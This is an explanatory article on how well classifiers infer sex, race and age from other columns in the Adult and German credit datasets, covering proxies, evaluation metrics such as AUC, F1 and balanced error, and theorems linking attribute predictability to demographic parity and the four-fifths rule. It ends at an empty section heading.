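# Inferring protected attributes from ordinary features: how well classifiers predict sex, race and age on the Adult and German credit datasets, and what follows for privacy and fairness

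## What is predicted, from what, and on which data

Software can often estimate a person's sex, race or age from records that do not state them. One example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a file of US census records that researchers use to test whether automated decisions are fair. Each row describes one person and includes columns for sex and "relationship" (roughly, the person's place in the household), whose six possible values include "Husband" and "Wife". If someone deletes the sex column, a married man's row will usually still contain "Husband", which reveals his sex. In rows without such a clear indicator, occupation, education and weekly working hours may each slightly change the odds that the person is male or female, and a statistical model can combine these small effects.

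A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law or a fairness rule forbids or restricts as a basis for treating people differently. An *ordinary feature* is any other recorded variable, such as occupation, loan amount or hours worked. A *proxy* is an ordinary feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. The value "Husband", for example, is a very strong proxy for sex. A *classifier* is a model that sorts records into categories using rules learned from earlier examples. A *sensitive-feature classifier* predicts a protected attribute from ordinary features.

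### Leaving the column out

Proxies matter because they can undermine *fairness through unawareness*, the obvious approach of preventing discrimination by leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning ways of predicting the attribute from the other features.

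*Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studies if-then rules that a computer extracts from past decisions. A rule such as "refuse applicants from this neighbourhood" doesn't mention race, but if nearly everyone in the neighbourhood is Black, it refuses mostly Black applicants. The paper gives a formal result that connects apparently safe rules to discriminatory ones through background knowledge, meaning facts from outside the dataset such as the neighbourhood's racial makeup, and tries it on the German credit data. A sequel, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2010), develops procedures for combining extracted rules with outside sources such as a census.

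The neighbourhood rule is an old practice called redlining. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) treat it as a case of discrimination through redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They had online advertising in mind, where the inputs may be months or years of a person's browsing. They argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, and they cite an informal study that predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends. They add that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it, so a lender could use one without having looked for it.

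Deleting the protected attribute can still be useful. In *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) trained models on both Adult and German credit with and without the protected attribute. Removing it did not eliminate unfairness in the predictions, and in some configurations increased it, but Valentim et al. still judged removal to be key to fairer models. How much deletion achieves depends on how much the remaining columns reveal about the attribute, and a sensitive-feature classifier is one way to measure this.

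### Training the classifier

The procedure is the usual one for any classifier, with a protected attribute in the place where income or credit risk would normally stand.

A classifier that predicts a protected attribute has to be trained and tested on records that state the attribute. This partly explains why the same few datasets are used so often. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, note that the earliest fairness paper they know of to use Adult, from 2009, used it partly because it had columns for sex, race and age.

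The researcher removes the attribute's column from the inputs and uses it as the target. The researcher must also remove any other column that restates the attribute, or the prediction is trivial.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep the outcome column (income in Adult, credit risk in the German data) among the inputs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Their sensitive-feature classifier uses the same features as their income or credit model, so its score measures what that model could reconstruct about a person's group. Someone filling gaps in an old file where the outcomes are already recorded might reasonably keep the column. The choice can change the result because the outcome itself carries information about a person's group. In Adult's training set, by the counts of Valentim and colleagues, women make up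 33% of all rows but only 15% of the rows with high income, so knowing only that a person earns over the threshold raises the probability that the person is a man from 67% to 85%.

The records must then be split so that the final score comes from people whose rows were not used to fit the model. Ceccon and colleagues use 80% of a table for training, 10% for validation (choosing the model's settings) and 10% for the test. A tenth of a large dataset is enough for a test, but a tenth of German credit is 100 people, of whom about 19 are 25 or younger, and the score for that group can vary considerably depending on who is selected. They therefore train each model ten times from different random starting points and report the mean and standard deviation.

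The model can be simple. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability, such as 0.8 that a person is a man. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Columns of words, such as occupation, must first be turned into numbers, usually by making a yes-or-no column for each possible value.

Finally, the researcher compares the predictions for the unseen records with the true attribute. Ceccon and colleagues score the predictions by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member.

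### The Adult data

Adult and German credit are the first and third most used datasets in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness research published between 2014 and June 2021. It lists 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS (criminal records from Florida) and 35 that used German credit. Adult and German credit are still in use, and *FairRF* (2026), which presents a method for making classifiers fairer, includes both among its test datasets.

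Adult has 48,842 records and 14 features, plus a label for whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", but Ding and colleagues traced the rows to the 1994 annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. Barry Becker, who made the extract, kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had an income above $100.

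That filter probably explains why Adult is 67% male, a figure reported in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). A related dataset from the 1994 and 1995 surveys, which also includes children and people without work, is 48% male. Of the 45,222 rows in Adult with no missing values, the only ones many researchers use, 86% are White. These shares are *base rates*, the share of records that belong to a given group, and any classifier's accuracy should be judged against them. A classifier that predicted "White" for all of those rows would be right 86% of the time.

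Without age, race and sex, eleven features are left:

- marital status and relationship
- occupation, class of employer and weekly hours
- education, once as a category and once as a number
- capital gains and capital losses
- native country
- a survey weight, which many researchers discard

Whether all of these features count as "ordinary" depends on which attributes are treated as protected. Ruggieri and colleagues (2010) list marital status among the grounds on which US federal law forbids discrimination, including in credit, and Ceccon and colleagues treat it as protected in some experiments. Most fairness studies on Adult treat only sex, race or age as protected and keep marital status and relationship as inputs, which makes sex much easier to predict.

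The income threshold also affects how accuracy should be interpreted. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 76th percentile of individual incomes overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. About 89% of the women in the data therefore fall below the threshold. A standard logistic regression classifies 85% of all incomes correctly and 92.7% of women's, but the higher figure for women reflects the threshold more than how well the model works for them.

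### The German credit data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) is much smaller, with 1,000 people, 20 features and a label of good or bad credit risk. The features describe the loan (amount, duration, purpose), the borrower's finances (checking account, savings, credit history, other debts) and personal circumstances, including job, housing, property and age. According to the documentation, classifying a bad customer as good counts five times as heavily as the reverse mistake.

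The loans date from 1973 to 1975 and came from a bank in southern Germany. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, everyone in the file had passed the bank's scrutiny and received a loan, and the sample includes extra bad loans to balance the two classes. The 30% share of bad risks is therefore higher than the bank's real rate. The file has no data on people the bank turned away, so any link between age and the other columns is a link among accepted borrowers.

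The German credit dataset has no race column. The closest field is "foreign worker", whose two codes are swapped in the original documentation. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected release. Sex is recorded only in combination with marital status, in values such as "male: single" and "female: divorced/separated/married". Researchers commonly split this field by sex and obtain 690 men and 310 women, although one of its codes mixes women with single men.

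Age is less ambiguous because it is recorded as a number. Researchers usually split it into two groups at 25, following earlier work that found the largest disparity there, but they differ on where to put people who are exactly 25. Le Quy and colleagues count them as young, which gives a young group of 19%. Valentim and colleagues count them as old, and the young group in their training sample is 15%.

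### Two ways to measure a gap

Whether a model can infer a person's group is a separate question from whether its decisions differ between groups. Fairness research has many measures of differences in decisions, two of which are very common.

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable decision. Write $\hat{y}=1$ for a favourable decision and $s$ for the group, with $a$ the historically advantaged group and $d$ the disadvantaged one:

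$$\text{DP} = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=a) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=d)$$

The *equal opportunity gap* makes the same comparison only among people who truly qualify, those whose actual outcome $y$ is 1:

$$\text{EO} = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=a,\, y=1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=d,\, y=1)$$

Zero means no gap on either measure. Computing the demographic parity gap from the recorded outcomes instead of a model's decisions gives the raw gap in the data. The table takes its figures for sex in Adult and age in German credit from Ceccon and colleagues, and its figures for sex in German credit from Le Quy and colleagues.

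| Groups compared | Favourable outcome | Share in group *a* | Share in group *d* | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | Income over $50,000 | 31.25% | 11.36% | 19.89 points |
| German credit, over 25 and 25 or under | Good risk | 72.84% | 57.89% | 14.95 points |
| German credit, men and women as usually coded | Good risk | 72.3% | 64.8% | 7.5 points |

A model that predicted every income in Adult correctly would have an equal opportunity gap of zero, because it would find all the high earners of both sexes, but its demographic parity gap would be the full 20 points. Hardt and colleagues take this as an argument against demographic parity, since closing the gap would mean deliberately misclassifying some people. They also point out, following Dwork and colleagues, that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified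 people from the other.

But equal opportunity uses the recorded outcome to determine who qualifies. If past discrimination has shaped that record, a model can reproduce the discrimination and still have an equal opportunity gap of zero. Ceccon and colleagues therefore consider demographic parity especially relevant in areas such as employment and credit, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. In Adult, even the raw gap is partly an artefact of the income threshold. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that both gaps changed substantially.

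Either gap can remain after the protected attribute is removed. Ceccon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult without the sex column, and it had an equal opportunity gap of 0.08. Among people who earned over $50,000, the model correctly identified about 8 percentage points more of the men than of the women.

### What people use the predictions for

Ceccon and colleagues already know each person's sensitive attributes, such as sex and age. They train classifiers to predict these attributes only to measure how strongly the other columns act as proxies for them. A high score means that a model trained on the same columns could treat the groups differently without receiving the attribute.

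Other researchers use the predictions to fill in missing group labels. Measuring either gap requires each person's group label, which organisations often lack. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give several reasons: European data protection law restricts collecting data on racial or ethnic origin, US rules require creditors to be fair without collecting applicants' race or sex, and some people decline to answer. An audit can use predicted labels instead, but poor predictions can make it overstate or understate the bias.

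A decision model can also use the predicted attribute. In *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, Oneto, Elders and colleagues (2018) note that separate models for men and women may be more accurate, but that using a person's sex to choose between them may be illegal. Their method predicts the group from the ordinary features, then applies the model for the predicted group, which is trained with fairness constraints. Two people with the same features therefore get the same treatment, whatever their actual sex. It is less clear whether a court that rejects the use of stated sex would accept predicted sex.

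The same technique can be used to infer something that a person chose not to disclose. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination. An employer with a good enough classifier could infer their gender from the rest of the application. This use requires more accurate individual predictions than measuring proxies does, because the employer needs the guess about a particular applicant to be right, whereas an average over thousands of records can be informative even when many individual guesses are wrong.

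## How AUC and F1 score a group prediction

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues scored their classifiers for sensitive features by AUC, accuracy and F1. The same predictions can get very different scores on these three measures.

A classifier gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of being a woman. Someone has to pick a threshold, often 0.5, to turn these scores into labels, and everyone who reaches it is labeled a woman. Accuracy and F1 depend only on the labels, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

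### Counting right and wrong labels

An invented sample has 330 women and 670 men, close to Adult's proportions. A classifier labels 350 people as women, and 250 of them are women. A *confusion matrix* lists the four possible results, where "positive" means only that a person belongs to the group being predicted, here women.

| | Labelled woman | Labelled man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) | 330 |
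| Men | 100 false positives (FP) | 570 true negatives (TN) | 670 |

The simpler measures are all ratios of these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{820}{1000} = 0.82$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{250}{350} = 0.71 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{250}{330} = 0.76$$

Precision is the chance that a person with the label "woman" really is one, which is what matters to an employer guessing one applicant's gender. Recall is the share of the women that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

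$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{500}{680} = 0.74$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A classifier with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the women has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

Scoring the same labels for men makes the 570 correctly labelled men the true positives and swaps the false positives with the false negatives, so F1 is 1140/1320, or 0.86. If a paper reports "F1 for sex" without naming the group, the figure could be for men or women.

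The *balanced error rate* avoids this problem by averaging the error rates of the two groups:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{FN}{TP+FN}+\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{330}+\frac{100}{670}\right) = 0.20$$

Women and men count equally here, however many there are of each. Some papers give balanced accuracy instead, which is 1 minus this number.

### Scoring the order

AUC needs no threshold. Suppose three women have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four men have 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one woman and one man. The woman at 0.9 outranks all four men. The women at 0.6 and 0.4 each outrank three, since both fall below the man at 0.7. So the classifier ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. With $n_w$ women, $n_m$ men and ties counting as half, the general formula is

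$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_m}\sum_{i \in \text{women}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{men}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

The sum is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Reversing the scores to rank men above women would give the same 10 pairs, so AUC, unlike F1, does not depend on which of the two groups the researcher picks as the positive class.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", here the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. This curve plots recall against the *false positive rate*, the share of men wrongly labelled women, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. In the small example, the curve rises to a recall of 1/3 when the threshold passes the woman at 0.9, moves right by 1/4 for the man at 0.7, rises to 1 for the other two women, and moves right by 3/4 for the last three men. The area is (1/4 × 1/3) + (3/4 × 1) = 10/12 again.

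If a researcher computes AUC from the yes-or-no predictions instead of the scores, many pairs tie and the result is exactly 1 − BER, where BER is the balanced error rate. For the sample of 1,000, that would be 0.80. This mistake usually gives a lower AUC than the scores would.

### What a classifier with no information gets

A classifier that ignores its inputs and labels everyone male has a recall of 1 for men, and its precision is simply the base rate of men. If that base rate is $\pi$, then

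$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

| Classifier | Base rate = accuracy | F1 for the larger group | BER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone male, Adult | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone male, German credit | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone White, Adult | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The AUC is 0.5 because everyone has the same score, so every pair is a tie. The balanced error rate is 0.5 because the classifier is always wrong about one group and never wrong about the other. Random guessing does no better on either measure. A classifier that labels a share $q$ of everyone as women at random is wrong about $1-q$ of the women and $q$ of the men, which average to one half.

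Published results include F1 values like these. For gender in German credit, one of the classifiers that Cornacchia and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.8166 on 100 test records. Labelling all 100 people male would give the same two scores if 69 of them were men. The classifier's AUC of 0.509 shows that it had learned almost nothing.

Labelling everyone a member of a group gives a lower F1 when the group is smaller. It gives 0.50 for women in Adult and 0.18 for a group that makes up 10% of a dataset. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore no better than this baseline for women in Adult, but a fair result for the smaller group.

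### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. If 10,000 men were added to the sample of 1,000 and the classifier labeled all of them correctly, the false positive rate would drop from 15% to under 1%, but F1 for women would still be 0.74. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade other models' answers, points out that a classifier can also have a high F1 while doing poorly on everyone outside the target group, and the all-male labels above are an extreme case of this.

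F1 also changes with the base rate, even if the classifier treats each group exactly as before. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 as a function of the base rate. With $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, its formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi(1+r) + (1-\pi) f}$$

At the sample's recall of 0.76 and false positive rate of 0.15, F1 for women would be 0.79 if they made up half of the file. It is 0.74 at their actual share of 33%, and would be 0.49 at 10%, because more men would then be wrongly classified as women than there are women in the file. A difference between F1 for sex in Adult and F1 for age in German credit therefore partly reflects the shares of women and young people in the two files.

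The threshold affects F1 just as much. In the example of seven people, F1 for women is 0.50 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.67 at 0.5, and 0.86 at 0.35. The AUC is the same at all three thresholds because the scores do not change.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, go further and advise against using F1 at all. They checked 32 measures for two properties. First, a measure should never give wrong probabilities a better score, on average, than the correct ones. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for how serious each kind of mistake is. F1 was the only measure that lacked both properties. They tested the measures on a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's estimates were too low, but correcting them made F1 worse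 at the usual 10% threshold.

They are concerned with medicine, where missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary operation. Someone inferring sex from census records may not have to weigh such harms, and F1 does at least describe the labels that person would use. But F1 can only be interpreted alongside the base rate and the threshold.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee usable labels. Dividing all seven scores in the example by ten keeps their order, so AUC is still 0.83. But the highest score is now 0.09, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels no one as a woman.

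The same operation ruins the classifier's *calibration*, the agreement between its probabilities and real frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a score of 0.3 are women. The tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues studied had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more of the tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Calibration matters to anyone who adds up probabilities to estimate how many women a file contains, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

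AUC is also an average over all pairs, and an average can hide a few people who are very easy to identify. Suppose 2% of the women in a file have a value that no man has, and nothing else in the file carries any information about sex. Those women outrank every man, and the remaining 98% tie with every man:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51$$

This file has no proxies by the usual reading, yet anyone who knows about the value can identify those women with certainty. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) found the same thing in simulated data, where one feature had a value that occurred in 1% of records. Even when 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group being predicted, compared with 20% of people overall, the feature's AUC was 0.51.

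So a low AUC means that the classifier does badly for most pairs of people, but it may still be able to infer some people's groups.

A milder version of the problem arises when two classifiers have similar AUCs but one is much better among the highest scores. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated such a pair and found that the full AUC did not distinguish them. They suggest measuring the area only up to a false positive rate of, say, 10%. Van Calster and colleagues dislike this partial area because it can no longer be read simply as a probability about pairs and because nothing in decision theory justifies the cut-off. It may still be useful for a sensitive-feature classifier, since someone who wants to single out individuals will start with the highest scores.

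### Race and other attributes with several groups

With more than two groups, the usual approach is to score each group against everyone else and then combine the results. For AUC, *KIGNet* (2025), a particle physics paper, takes the unweighted mean of these scores.

F1 can be averaged across groups in at least three ways. A *macro* average gives each group equal weight, however small it is. A *weighted* average counts each group in proportion to its size. A *micro* average pools all the labels before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when each person gets exactly one label.

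A useless classifier can look good or bad depending on how its F1 scores are averaged. Suppose a dataset has 860 White, 100 Black and 40 Asian people, and a classifier labels all 1,000 of them White. F1 is 0.92 for White people and 0 for the other two groups, so the weighted F1 is 0.80 and the macro F1 is 0.31. Macro recall, the mean of the three recalls, is 0.33, which is the expected value for any guess that ignores the data when there are three groups.

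Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, compared these averages and found macro recall the easiest to defend. Macro recall is the chance that the classifier correctly labels a random person from a randomly chosen group, and it doesn't change when one group becomes more common. With two groups, it is the same as balanced accuracy.

Macro F1 changes with each group's share of the data. It is 0.80 in the sample of 330 women and 670 men, but would be 0.70 if women were only 10% of the file and each group's error rate stayed the same. Weighting the groups equally does not prevent this, because each group's precision depends on how large the other groups are.

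Papers also use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. Some compute F1 for each group and average the results, while others average precision and recall over the groups and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. This happens when one group has high precision and very low recall and another has the reverse. Each group's F1 is then close to 0, but average precision and average recall are both near one half. One team in a public competition trained its system for the first version and learned too late that the organisers used the second.

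### Precision-recall curves for rare groups

Many researchers think that AUC overstates how well classifiers perform when the group is rare, and prefer the *precision-recall curve*, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average of the precision values measured at each member of the group, going down the ranking. In the example of seven people, precision is 1/1 at the first woman, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, which averages to 0.81. A classifier with no information would score the base rate, here 3/7.

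*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues for the precision-recall curve because the false positive rate, which AUC uses, can be small even when a classifier makes many mistakes. The rate divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number outside the group, which may be very large. Say a group has 100 members in a file of 10,000, and a classifier finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or 495 people. Only 14% of those flagged belong to the group, yet the AUC is 0.875 even when computed from the yes-or-no labels alone. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, gives a similar reason for preferring the precision-recall area.

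Richardson and colleagues reply that AUC conceals nothing, because anyone can work out precision from a point on the ROC curve and the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and ran each simulation 1,000 times. AUC stayed the same at every ratio, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. At one point on a classifier's ROC curve, precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99. Neither subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area nor dividing the area by it made results from different datasets comparable.

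McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers which state that the precision-recall area is better for rare groups, 167 of them without any citation. Their own analysis locates the difference elsewhere. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen group member, $f(t)$ the false positive rate at that threshold and $F(t)$ the share of all records that score above it. Then

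$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[f(t)] \qquad\qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

where AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Few records score above a high threshold, so $F(t)$ is small there and the mistakes count for more. Swapping two neighbouring records that are in the wrong order improves AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC most near the top.

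If positives are more common in one part of the population, that part tends to fill the top of the ranking, and choosing models by AUPRC favours it. McDermott and colleagues proved this for an extreme case and then tested it on four datasets, including Adult, with sex and race as the groups. The results were mixed where the groups' rates were similar, but the bias toward the group with the higher rate grew with the difference in rates (a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute). Their models predicted outcomes such as income, but by the same logic, someone who tunes a race classifier by AUPRC would improve it most in parts of the population where the group is common, and neglect the group's members elsewhere.

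The argument for AUC is stronger when measuring proxies, because the score has to compare datasets and attributes with different base rates, and AUPRC depends on the base rate. But AUC's critics are right that a person who acts on individual guesses about a rare group needs to know how many of those guesses are wrong. Neither AUC nor AUPRC gives that number directly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both for this purpose and instead measures how many members of the group a classifier can find while the share of false positives among the people it flags stays under a fixed limit.

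### What to report with a score

Papers often leave out what a reader would need to interpret the number. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers for language-processing competitions and found that 24% gave a formula for their main measure and 11% a sensible argument for choosing it. For a sensitive-feature classifier, the minimum is:

- the group that counts as positive or, with several groups, the score for each one and the formula for any average
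- the base rate of each group in the test data
- the threshold and how the researchers chose it (*VAE-Inf* flags as many records as the group has members, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal)
- the features that stayed in, above all relationship and marital status in Adult, and whether the income or credit outcome was among them
- the score of the best trivial classifier on the same test data
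- the spread over repeated random splits

The spread matters most for German credit. Over ten repetitions, Ceccon and colleagues found a standard deviation in AUC of 0.0025 for sex in Adult and 0.038 for age in German credit, about fifteen times as much. The German test set has only 19 or so young people, and each accounts for a nineteenth of the AUC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by about 0.05. A test set with the same share of the Adult data has about 1,500 women, and the same move changes the AUC by less than 0.001. A difference of 0.03 between two methods would be large on Adult but could easily be chance on a single split of German credit.

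## Mathematical results linking predictability to unequal decisions

Suppose a lender accepts men at a higher rate than women. Someone who sees only its decisions could do better than chance at guessing applicants' sex by guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected. If the lender used only ordinary features, those features must carry information about sex, so a large gap in decisions is possible only where the features predict the group well. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this observation into a theorem about a rule of thumb from US employment law.

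### The four-fifths rule and Feldman's theorem

In US law, a selection process has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court made a company stop selecting workers by high school diplomas and intelligence tests, which were correlated with race. Under the *four-fifths rule* of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. To satisfy the rule, a firm that hires 60% of its male applicants would need to hire at least 48% of its female applicants. Breaking the rule isn't automatically illegal, since an employer can argue business necessity.

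Feldman and colleagues wanted a test for an auditor who has the data but can't see the algorithm. The auditor tries to predict the group from the other columns, and the theorem relates how well this works to the four-fifths rule.

Let $b$ be the share of the disadvantaged group that a decision rule accepts, and $p$ the share of the advantaged group. Now read "accepted" as "advantaged" and "rejected" as "disadvantaged". This guess is wrong about the accepted members of the disadvantaged group, a share $b$, and about the rejected members of the advantaged group, a share $1-p$. Its balanced error rate is therefore

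$$\text{BER} = \frac{b + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{p-b}{2}$$

If the decisions break the four-fifths rule, then

$$\frac{b}{p} \le 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 1.25\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad p-b \ge \frac{b}{4}$$

and putting this into the first line gives the theorem:

$$\text{BER} \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{8}$$

For example, a firm that hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women has a ratio of 0.67. By the theorem, its decisions predict sex with a balanced error of at most 0.5 − 0.40/8 = 0.45. The actual error is (0.40 + 0.40)/2 = 0.40, which is lower than the bound because the firm's ratio is well below the rule's threshold. If the firm hired 48% of the women, the bound and the actual error would both be 0.44.

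The recorded outcomes in German credit are close to this limiting case. Good risks make up 57.89% of the younger group and 72.84% of the older group, a ratio of 0.795. A lender that accepted exactly the good risks would therefore narrowly break the four-fifths rule. Its decisions would predict the age group with a balanced error of 0.425, just under the bound of 0.428.

The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose a classifier predicts the group with a balanced error of at most $1/2 - b/8$, where $b$ is now the share of the disadvantaged group that it mislabels as advantaged. If a lender accepts everyone the classifier labels advantaged, the same algebra gives $p - b \ge b/4$, so the lender breaks the four-fifths rule. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to any threshold $\tau$ in place of 0.8, and the bound becomes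 $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - 1\right)$.

To certify a dataset, Feldman and colleagues estimate $b$ from the recorded outcomes and look for the classifier that predicts the protected attribute with the lowest balanced error. If that error is above $1/2 - b/8$, they declare the data free of disparate impact. In Adult, 11.36% of women have high incomes, so the threshold is 0.486 and the data would pass only if sex were almost unpredictable.

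They tried the test on Adult, German credit and a firefighters' promotion exam, along with versions of each dataset that they had altered to reveal less about the group. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict the outcome. Almost none of the versions that passed the test produced decisions below the four-fifths threshold, and the few that did were very close to it.

When a decision rule accepts very few members of the disadvantaged group, $b$ is small and the bound approaches 0.5, which is too weak to be useful. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that a decision rule can violate the four-fifths rule by any margin and still predict the group almost no better than chance. If a firm hires one in a thousand male applicants and no women, the ratio of acceptance rates is zero, but the balanced error is 0.4995. A certificate based on past outcomes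 therefore doesn't cover a future lender that is much more selective. Menon and Williamson also show that the ratio is never more than twice the balanced error, so decisions that predict the group with a balanced error of 0.40 or less always violate the four-fifths rule.

### The largest gap that the features allow

The dependence on $b$ disappears if one measures the difference between the acceptance rates instead of their ratio. The difference $p-b$ is the demographic parity gap, and rearranging the first equation above gives

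$$\text{DP} = 1 - 2\,\text{BER}$$

This is an exact equality for any decision rule, with BER still the error from reading "accepted" as "advantaged". Let $\text{BER}^*$ be the lowest balanced error that any classifier could achieve with the same features. A decision rule that uses only those features is itself one of these classifiers, so its error cannot be lower. Therefore

$$\text{DP} \le 1 - 2\,\text{BER}^*$$

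If the best possible classifier of a protected attribute has a balanced error of 0.35, no decision based on the same features can produce a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two groups' acceptance rates, whatever the decision is about. A lender could reach this limit by accepting only the applicants whom that classifier labels advantaged. The limit applies in both directions, because swapping "accept" and "reject" reverses the sign of the gap without changing its size.

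Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, use this argument to protect data that one company sells to another. The seller doesn't know what the buyer will predict, and the buyer may not care about fairness or may want to discriminate. If even the best classifier predicts group membership poorly from the data, the seller knows that neither kind of buyer can use the data to produce a large gap between groups.

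The limit also has a direct meaning in terms of the data. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that $1 - 2\,\text{BER}^*$ equals the *total variation distance* between the two groups' features:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|\Pr(x \mid a) - \Pr(x \mid d)\big|$$

Here $x$ runs over every possible combination of feature values. Suppose the only feature is a job category with three values. Men are split 50%, 30% and 20% among them, and women 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and half their sum is 30 points. Accepting only people in the first category produces the same 30-point gap, because it accepts 50% of men and 20% of women.

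For the equal opportunity gap, the same argument applies only to people who truly qualify, so the gap's limit depends on how well the features predict group membership among those people. An AUC measured on everyone doesn't determine this limit, because the features could predict sex well among high earners and poorly among everyone else.

### From an AUC to a gap

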